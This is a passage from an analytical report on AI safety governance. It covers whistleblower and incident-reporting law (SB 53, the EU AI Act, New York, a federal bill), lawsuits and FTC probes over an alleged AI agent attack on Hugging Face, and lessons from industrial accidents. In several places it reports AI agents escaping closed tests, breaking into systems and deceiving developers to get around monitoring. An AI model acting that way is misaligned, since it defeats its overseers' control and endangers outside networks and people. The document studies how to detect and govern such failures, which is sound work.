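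Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

The act also does not define retaliation. Nuclear regulators lost a dispute over whether an internal complaint and a period of paid leave counted as retaliation against the former Tennessee Valley Authority employee. A California court may likewise have to decide whether a manager retaliates against an AI researcher by no longer inviting her to meetings.

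### The channel and the reports to the state

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

These are sensible responses to problems that investigators found elsewhere. Boeing employees did not always learn what happened to their reports, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's directors ever saw the emails about monitoring. Updating someone who reported anonymously also requires a two-way channel, which investigators can also use to ask that person questions.

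Under SB 53, an employee can use the reporting channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore make a proper report and still lack SB 53's protection if a manager worked out who sent it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favor the employee. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in, for example, her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance of that, the company would probably lose, though it would meet the ordinary civil standard. A judge considering a temporary order, such as one keeping her in her job, must also take into account the "chilling effect" on her colleagues. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark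 on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with making companies tell staff about their rights, which they must do through workplace notices or a yearly written notice.

Companies also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualified.

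The 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI found out what its agents had done 12 days after its test began, and Anthropic apparently took more than two months to find the false murder tip. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own framework, misleads the public about its compliance or fails to report an incident. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalty clause does not cover retaliation, for which the employee has to sue.

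### An evaluator reports an unmonitored test

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large AI company discovers on June 1 that nobody is monitoring the agents in a hacking test. She believes the agents could escape the test and damage hospital or power networks badly enough to count as catastrophic. She tells her director, who replies that the model will be released on June 22, as planned.

| Date | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
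|---|---|---|
| June 1 | She tells her director | The company may not punish her, if her belief is reasonable |
| June 3 | She reports again through the anonymous channel | The company has to give her updates on its investigation |
| June 22 | The company releases the model | It must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments |
| By about July 3 | She receives her first update | The update must describe the investigation and any action taken |
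| Within about three months | Officers and directors receive the report | The company must share it with them at least once a quarter |

The company could obey all of these clauses and still release the model before it owed her an update. The test might be over even sooner, since the July attack developed in three days. When the update is due, the company can truthfully tell her that managers reviewed her concern and decided to do nothing. SB 53 does not require them to give reasons or have someone outside the project examine the concern.

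She could also go to the attorney general. If the company's framework promised monitoring, the state could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. But the temporary orders in the whistleblower section are meant to protect her job, and nothing in the act lets her or the state stop the test while they investigate. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, can keep a reactor shut, and it sends inspectors to find out whether workers are willing to report.

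SB 53 therefore makes raising a concern safer and directors more likely to hear of it, but leaves the decision to the company. A short mandatory hold on the test until someone independent of the release had answered her would have done more in this case than another update. The act at least produces a dated record that the directors received her warning, which could matter a great deal if something later went wrong.

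### The European Union's broader protection

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to breaches of the act. Under the act's original timetable, this protection began on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards. For the first eight months or so, people could report a breach of the AI Act securely but had no specific protection if their employer found out, unless the breach also involved an area of law that the EU's whistleblower directive already covered, such as product safety.

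The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. An employer has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and normally three months to give feedback, which is slower than California's monthly updates. But under the directive, someone who gets no appropriate response can eventually go public and still be protected. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. If the invented evaluator had worked in Paris, she might have been able to take her warning to a newspaper before June 22.

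She would first have needed a breach of EU law to report, because the directive does not generally cover dangers that are legal. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, so an unmonitored test could well count as a breach. The fines are also much larger than California's, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

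The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, however, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but European law probably cannot protect her from dismissal for doing so.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. In October 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it, MultiState (2025) suggested that two similar state laws might better withstand a federal challenge. Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and its requirements begin on January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

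The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law already protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Most other states protect only reports of legal violations, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

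Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar test nationwide. Federal whistleblower law has for decades protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required those dangers to be catastrophic. The bill would protect reports made inside the company or to the government. It would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them.

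Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December 2026 there was no obvious public sign that either version had become law. Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again.

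| Law | Who can use it | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Yes, if catastrophic | In force |
| EU directive and AI Act | Staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants | Generally no | In force for AI since August |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | In force |
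| Federal bill | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not passed |

Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The wording of the final bill would determine whether Congress overrode only California's rules on frameworks and incident reports or also its protection of staff from retaliation.

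### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

Reporting laws have little effect on a company that continues despite a warning, but lawsuits can make that choice more expensive. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, so a court may have to hear evidence about the company's safety culture as well as its procedures.

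The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, both much older than SB 53. Neither has SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under the competition law, the state can seek $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million users, one defendant could owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders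 ending the practices. An order to monitor every test would probably affect the next evaluator's warning more than a small fine would.

OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's four break-ins support the claim that other labs face the problem too. But that claim is a weak answer on foreseeability, because a problem every lab faces is easier to foresee. The state still has to prove its allegations, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control does not alone show how many were dangerous.

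The state also describes in its complaint how hard it was to investigate OpenAI from outside, saying the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Bonta served one of these subpoenas on September 30. A lawsuit gives the state stronger means to obtain internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

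The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, Walker reported on September 30 (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies demands for documents on their safety incidents, according to Curi (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). A person familiar with the investigation said each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026).

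The marketing materials matter because the agency can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff told managers at the time. An internal warning could then help show that a public assurance was deceptive, even if the danger staff warned about never caused harm.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). By early December, the agency had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

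### Whether lawsuits make companies write less down

Executives who read these cases could conclude that the mistake was to have the warning in writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release costs $10 million. Executives think there is a 2% chance of an accident, and a 10% chance that a court would then make the company pay $1 billion. The expected cost of going ahead is $2 million, so they go ahead. With a written warning on file, the chance of losing in court rises to 60% and the expected cost to $12 million, so they delay, which is the purpose of liability. But the company's expected cost would have been $8 million lower if the evaluator had never written the warning down, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage written warnings.

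Staff at Watts Bar removed a damaging phrase from a report, and AI companies could go further by telling staff to discuss risks only in person or to copy a lawyer on every message. Employees who joined later would find no record of the danger, and the company would find it harder to learn from its near misses.

Several parts of the law encourage companies to document risks and warnings rather than hide them. SB 53 requires written frameworks, incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the updates companies owe anonymous reporters also create a record. A company accused of retaliation needs good records to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had another reason for a dismissal. Destroying evidence is also legally risky once a dispute is likely. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according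 to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Prosecutors can also accuse a company of hiding warnings. When Florida sued OpenAI in June, the state's attorney general alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

None of this covers a warning that somebody decided not to write, so the objection is strongest for emails and chat messages, where the two OpenAI employees raised their concern about monitoring. SB 53 keeps employees' reports and incident reports out of public records requests, but it does not offer companies the kind of leniency American pilots get for reporting promptly. Executives would have a reason to keep the memo if the penalty were lower for a company that had examined the warnings before an incident and reported the incident early. The lower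 penalty should not apply to a company that read the memo and did nothing.

### No public figures yet

California has published no figures on how many AI employees have used the new protections. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Both reports will use anonymised data combined across companies. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many reports their internal channels receive, and the EU's AI Office does not appear to have published the number received through its own reporting tool.

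The first numbers will probably be small, because only a few companies are large enough and only some of their staff qualify. Like hotline counts, they will be hard to interpret. It would be more useful to know how many concerns each company's staff raised internally before a release, and in how many of those cases the company changed its plans.

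## What the cases share, and how far they apply to AI

A warning works only if somebody reports it, it reaches a person with authority, and that person changes the decision. The table applies this test to the main cases.

| Case | Did someone report it? | Did it reach authority? | Did it change the decision? | What happened to those who reported? | What opposed the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
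| Texas City, before March 2005 | Yes, in studies, audits and a staff survey | Yes, refinery managers and London executives | Only slightly, through smaller budget cuts | No known punishment, but some staff feared it | Cost targets, and bonuses that weighted cost five times as heavily as safety |
| Boeing door plug, before January 2024 | Yes, in audits and reports to Speak Up | Yes, senior leaders | Not in time; Boeing kept revising the instruction | Some workers feared reprisals | Pressure to keep aircraft moving through the factory |
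| Starliner launch, June 2024 | Yes, engineers had recorded the thruster failures | Yes, NASA formally accepted the risk | No | No known punishment | Launch dates and the wish for a second supplier |
| Starliner return, August 2024 | Yes, openly | Yes | Yes, the capsule came back empty | Resistance, in meetings where people yelled | The wish for a second supplier, and the programme's reputation |
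| Watts Bar, 2015–2016 | Weakly inside the plant, then to outside bodies | Partly; staff toned down one report, but the NRC heard directly | Not the start-up, but the NRC later demanded changes | Managers took one operator off shift after a concern | The refuelling schedule |
| OpenAI's test monitoring, before July 2026 | Yes, two employees sent emails | Yes, top executives | No, according to the employees | No known punishment | The release date |

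Anthropic is missing because there is no public sign that any employee warned about its tests before they went wrong.

Most of these warnings reached somebody who could have acted on them but didn't. Challenger is the main exception, because the officials who approved that launch never heard the engineers' objection.

But the table probably exaggerates how often warnings fail at the last stage. Investigators can find the email or audit report that carried a warning to an executive, but they have no record of a worry that an engineer kept to herself. At Watts Bar, consultants interviewed randomly chosen operators without waiting for an accident, and they found the clearest evidence in any of these cases that people were keeping concerns to themselves. Similar interviews at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have found more than two worried employees.

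The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts eleven compliance failures from other industries into institutional, procedural and performance failures. In an institutional failure, executives lack the commitment to make the rules work. In a procedural failure, procedures and training do not match the policy. In a performance failure, an employee or a machine does not follow the process. Boeing's problem with its 50-page instruction on removing parts was largely procedural, so clearer writing and better training could have helped. Neither would have fixed the institutional failure of the executives who reportedly answered a question about monitoring with a release date.

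### The trouble with learning from accidents

Investigators chose most of these cases because something had gone wrong, which makes ignored warnings look more informative than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers at 80 of 100 plants have ignored a serious warning, and that this doubles the yearly risk of a major accident from 1% to 2%. Over ten years, the 80 plants would have about 16 accidents and the other 20 about two. Investigators would find an ignored warning before 16 of the 18 accidents, or 89%. If ignoring warnings made no difference, they would still find one before about 80% of accidents. Someone who had only the accident files could hardly tell these two situations apart.

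Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that finding a cause is a social process that can never be completely free of bias. People at work constantly adjust to the conditions they meet, for example by giving up some thoroughness to save time, and these adjustments usually work. The operators at Texas City who habitually overfilled the tower were making this kind of adjustment, and it looked reckless only after the explosion.

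Accidents blamed on ignored warnings sometimes have a different cause. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, prosecutors argued that audits had criticised the site's safety systems and that the companies had not taken the findings seriously. According to SHP's *IOSH conference 2012 warp factor*, the audits had been generally positive, and the companies had reviewed them thoroughly and acted on them. The problem was that the auditors had paid too little attention to day-to-day operations, which a company would not correct just by taking its audits more seriously.

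A clean record can mislead people as well. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey 2009), a review of research on safety culture, describes how Scott Sagan searched previously classified archives to learn why the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found repeated near misses, and he found that people had violated protocols during crises. Planners had written at least ten scenarios for how an accidental detonation might happen, but none matched what happened in 1968, when a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. The weapons' conventional explosives went off, but a design feature prevented a nuclear explosion.

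Some of the evidence in the table avoids this problem. The NRC acted at Watts Bar without an accident, and NASA's decision to bring Starliner home without its crew is a case where dissent succeeded. The Baker Panel compared five refineries with the same owner, only one of which had exploded.

### Why a company cannot install a culture

Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, thinks culture emerges from what people do every day, including their conflicts, so nobody can reliably engineer its effects. She objects to the way engineers and managers talk about safety culture. Much of the research treats it either as a set of attitudes to measure and correct or as an organisation to design.

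Her main complaint is that this research hardly mentions power. Managers and workers may all want to be safe, but they do not gain equally from a shutdown or have an equal say in ordering one. Talk of culture often makes the people with the least authority responsible for safety. She noted that the Baker Panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages. In her reading, BP understood safety culture rather shallowly, as a matter of what individuals did, while the panel described systemic problems such as underfunding and routine overtime.

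Kroll and colleagues share her worry that engineers treat culture like an operating system to install. In their account, a culture can let a junior pilot override a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

The cases mostly support this view. A campaign to encourage speaking up would have done little for the two OpenAI employees who had already spoken up. But Silbey may be too pessimistic about deliberate change. The American scheme that lets pilots report to NASA was deliberate, and reports rose sharply. She could reply that the scheme worked by changing who held power, because NASA cannot take away a pilot's licence.

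That reply is useful for designing a governance programme because it suggests changing who can affect a decision before trying to change attitudes. Silbey wants research on what she calls countervailing centres of power, groups whose interests differ from management's. For example, insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories to cut their losses from fires by testing electrical appliances.

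Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts are scarce and can move to a company they think is serious about safety. This gives a well-known researcher more influence than a refinery operator has, but it helps a junior evaluator much less.

### The case for applying these lessons to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is much less exceptional than many people in the field believe. Accidents often come from how people, machines and incentives interact, and can happen even when every part works as designed. Developers, however, tend to treat safety as a property of a model that they can show with test scores.

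Kroll and colleagues find the same conditions before disasters in different industries, including a constant rush. The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Soviet leaders rushed to build nuclear power stations, and engineers ignored design flaws in the years before Chernobyl. Kroll and colleagues see a similar rush in AI companies that talk about a race and release one product after another with little time to stabilise any of them. This closely matches David Robinson's description of clever people at OpenAI who were always hurrying.

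They chose disasters to illustrate the lessons without comparing these cases with organisations that rushed and had no accident, which weakens their argument. They also set aside risks from hypothetical future AI, so their argument covers today's systems better than the far more capable ones that worried Robinson.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes those future risks seriously and still reaches a compatible conclusion. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Some of the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2026, such as cutting off live internet access during tests, were not new.

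### The case against

Even people who want AI companies to develop a safety culture expect it to be hard. Pilots agree on what a crash is and may die in one, whereas AI developers disagree about which risks matter most, and many of the harms would fall on other people or come later. Nuclear operators can practise for known emergencies, and the drills remind them of the danger, but an AI company has fewer known emergencies to rehearse. Its habits come from universities, where few researchers have had to think about the dangers of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

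Another difficulty is that a safety culture may take longer to develop than the five years Anthropic has existed. A group of five hospitals in Iowa set out to copy the habits of unusually reliable organisations, such as aircraft carriers. By its own account, it took eight or nine years to reduce serious safety events to zero.

Critics on AI safety forums argue that checklists help in aviation because crews know most of the ways a flight can go wrong. If AI companies copy such practices without that knowledge, the critics warn, staff will follow expensive procedures that catch no problems. Staff will then notice that skipping a step never causes harm and skip more steps, so a badly chosen safety programme could produce the normalisation of deviance it was supposed to prevent.

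The LessWrong essay *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* makes the related point that people learn to ignore rules that seem to slow work for no good reason. It suggests separating the important rules from those that exist mainly to protect the company from blame.

#### Which lessons survive the objections

The critics are right that an AI company can't assume another industry's technical checks will work for it. Engineers at a refinery know that a tower must not overfill, but nobody has an equally dependable list of the ways AI agents might escape a test. A company that borrows such a checklist would have to show that each item catches a problem in AI systems.

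Mature industries do not know all their hazards either. By 2002, leaks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, but according to Silbey, no engineer had considered that the deposits they left could corrode the steel. Uncertainty about hazards is a reason to take odd reports seriously, and that habit should transfer well to AI.

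Addressing most of the failures in the table also required no special theory of the technology. OpenAI's executives didn't need to understand why agents cooperate to ask who was watching the tests.

Other industries offer little help with one difference, the use of AI to oversee AI. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly do this, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself. James Reason's reporting culture assumes that a person notices something and decides whether to mention it. At an AI company, a monitoring program may detect the problem first, and the company has to decide in advance what the program's alerts can stop. Employees' fear of reporting matters less there, but managers can still ignore an alert or raise the threshold that triggers it.

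### What an AI governance programme would need

#### Stop rules agreed in advance

Large internet companies already use a stop rule for outages. Kroll and colleagues cite it as evidence that software can be managed like other engineering. Engineers agree on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service meant to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up the budget, the company delays new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they then face a formal review, which discourages overrides.

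An AI company could apply the same idea to near misses. For example, if an agent got out of a closed test, the company would stop every test with the same setup until someone outside the team had explained how it happened. That way, staff would not have to win an argument about the release date each time.

There is fairly good evidence that stop rules work for outages, but much weaker evidence that they work for AI safety. An outage costs an internet company money, so its leaders want the rule to work. They may not want a rule that delays a profitable model to protect other people. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which shows how easily a company can drop such a rule when it becomes expensive.

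Managers could also evade a stop rule by deciding that an event does not count, as NASA did when it failed to declare a mishap after Starliner's docking. Someone outside the project should therefore classify events. A company could agree to loosen a rule only for models it has not yet begun to train, so that nobody could change the rule to help a model that was already late.

#### A reviewer who gains nothing from release

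The evidence that pay and promotion can compromise reviewers is strong, particularly at Boeing, where the same supervisor could set an engineer's pay and help audit that engineer's work for the FAA.

Independence may not solve the problem. NASA's independent engineers did not prevent Starliner's launch, partly because the agency lacked the data to judge Boeing's design. A reviewer at an AI company would need access to test results and the power to delay a release, as well as a separate line of management.

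Company stock makes it harder for reviewers at AI companies to be independent. A reviewer with $2 million in stock would lose $100,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 5%. The company could instead pay reviewers in cash or in a fund that holds shares in many companies.

A company could get around all this by choosing a reviewer who rarely objects, or by making the job a two-year posting after which the reviewer returns to the product team. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information or influence can create an appearance of scrutiny without changing anything. Two useful checks are whether the reviewer has ever delayed a release and what job the previous reviewer got next.

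#### A deadline for answering each concern

The evidence for deadlines is the thinnest. There seems to be no study of whether they lead to better decisions, so the case for them rests mainly on what happens without them. The FAA left allegations of interference at Boeing open for more than a year, and the monthly updates that SB 53 requires can arrive after a dangerous test is over.

The deadline should therefore depend on the activity. A concern about a release needs an answer before the release, and one about a running test may need an answer within hours. If nobody answers in time, the test should pause. Otherwise, managers who want to continue have a reason to delay answering.

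The easiest way for managers to cheat is to meet every 48-hour deadline with a poor answer, such as saying that they reviewed the concern and will take no action. Requiring written reasons would help, especially if an independent reviewer read a random sample of them. Staff could also misuse the rule to delay a colleague's project, so the reviewer would need the power to dismiss weak concerns quickly.

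#### A route outside management

This recommendation has the best support. The evidence is NASA's reporting scheme for pilots and the NRC's early intervention at Watts Bar. The two cases come from different industries, and in both the outside body had no stake in the work it heard about, though neither case is a controlled experiment.

The outside body also needs to be able to investigate. A company might hire an outside firm to run a hotline, then have every report forwarded to the managers whom staff distrust. It could also leave its confidentiality rules so vague that nobody dares to report. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that partly concerned their contact with an outside evaluator. After that, a written list of what staff may share, and with whom, would be more useful than a general promise not to retaliate.

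#### Measures of trust as well as counts of reports

The number of reports alone is ambiguous because a company with a healthier safety culture may receive more of them. Asking staff whether they trust the reporting channel can help explain a change in the number. The National Academies recommend regular assessments of safety culture, which can give early signs of trouble and show staff what became of their concerns.

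However, surveys have a poor record of predicting accidents. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with investigations of a gas blowout there a year later, and found that the survey had little predictive value. In another case, an assessment rated a helicopter squadron as very mature in how it balanced safety against its missions and how it dealt with rule-breaking. Soon afterwards, one of its helicopters had an accident while taxiing, and investigators named problems in both areas among the causes.

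In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2017) found that questionnaires and interviews gave different pictures of Norway's rail administration, and concluded that questionnaires alone were not enough for assessing safety culture. The administration worked hard to improve after its 2010 assessment, but a follow-up study the next year suggested that this work suffered from the same organisational shortcomings it was meant to fix.

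Barry Strauch of the NTSB suggested another method in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), which is to infer a company's culture from its decisions. For an AI company, this could mean checking what managers did about a random sample of past concerns. A survey is still better for finding out who is afraid to report concerns, since people who never report do not appear in that sample.

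Published documents are a poor substitute for either method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of 12 AI companies 10% or less for risk culture. It marked OpenAI down because the company's framework did not promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate policy, but neither document shows whether employees believe it.

Managers can game a survey by coaching staff or, as TVA did, by switching to a less experienced survey firm. An outside organisation should ask a random sample of staff the same questions each year and publish how many refused to answer.

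### Auditing the company as well as the model

An outside auditor could check whether a company does any of this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent experts deep access to confidential information so they can verify AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They found that outside assessments mostly test models and comparatively rarely examine safety culture.

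They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A company may control its main product well while running riskier models internally. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, could have missed the internal prototype in OpenAI's July test.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance.

| Level | What auditors would do | When it is possible |
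|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine one system over a few weeks or months and interview key staff about reporting lines | Now; a few pilots exist |
| 2 | Spend at least several months on company practices, read decision records and escalation logs, and interview staff across departments | From 2026, with investment in methods and confidentiality |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything that worries them | Not yet |
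| 4 | Verify continuously, in a way designed to catch deliberate deception | Not yet |

Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could properly trace a warning to a decision. The auditor could pick concerns from the log, read the replies and ask the people involved whether the log is accurate. The auditor would also need to interview randomly chosen staff, because a log contains only what people were willing to report.

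But audits at levels 1 and 2 are less likely to catch deliberate deception than honest mistakes. An auditor who read only the final version of the consultants' report at Watts Bar would have had no reason to suspect that staff had edited it.

Auditors may also depend too heavily on a few large clients for their income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose financial auditors failed to prevent catastrophic frauds, as warnings about this. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so an auditor might have just two equally large clients and could lose half its income by offending one. They recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before auditors take jobs at companies they have audited. They also recommend that a publicly approved body oversee the auditors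 and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers could benefit if audits became common. The contributors' concern about conflicts of interest also applies to their own proposal, but they discuss it openly.

They prefer mostly private auditors under government oversight, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. That is a reasonable concern, but private auditors would lack the NRC's legal power over a plant. At a company whose managers do not care about safety, an audit may become another formality. It could still help if the company cannot keep the findings secret, because customers, insurers and regulators could then learn of the problem.

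### What voluntary schemes can do

Companies can also check each other. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found that groups of companies working together had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They think AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading developers, could play a similar part because the companies have the expertise.

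American nuclear companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every reactor. Each company therefore had an interest in whether its competitors were careful. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to evaluate its members' plants. Brundage and colleagues use the same accident as an example of how one company's failure can set back a whole industry.

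AI companies do not yet seem to have the same incentive. Anthropic completed a record share offering four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and after Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Investors evidently did not abandon the industry over either company's failures. A worse accident could change that, but companies would then start cooperating only after the damage had been done.

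RAND studied seven American security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for AI security. It concluded that competition and inconsistent commitments cast doubt on whether AI companies can regulate themselves adequately. It also warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep small companies out. Kroll and colleagues argue that companies can bind themselves to preventing outages, because outages drive customers away, but that outside pressure is necessary where safety conflicts with both their short-term and long-term interests.

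Nuclear power and aviation had that outside pressure as well as their voluntary schemes. The nuclear industry's own evaluators were already at work when operators at Watts Bar became afraid to speak, but it was the NRC that publicly demanded a remedy. Pilots report voluntarily, but the FAA grants the leniency they receive.

Aviation's leaders asked for federal regulation because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential until the government made flying safer. Congress passed it in 1926. AI companies already have many customers, so they have less commercial reason to ask for regulation, though OpenAI's leaders have proposed common safety checks.
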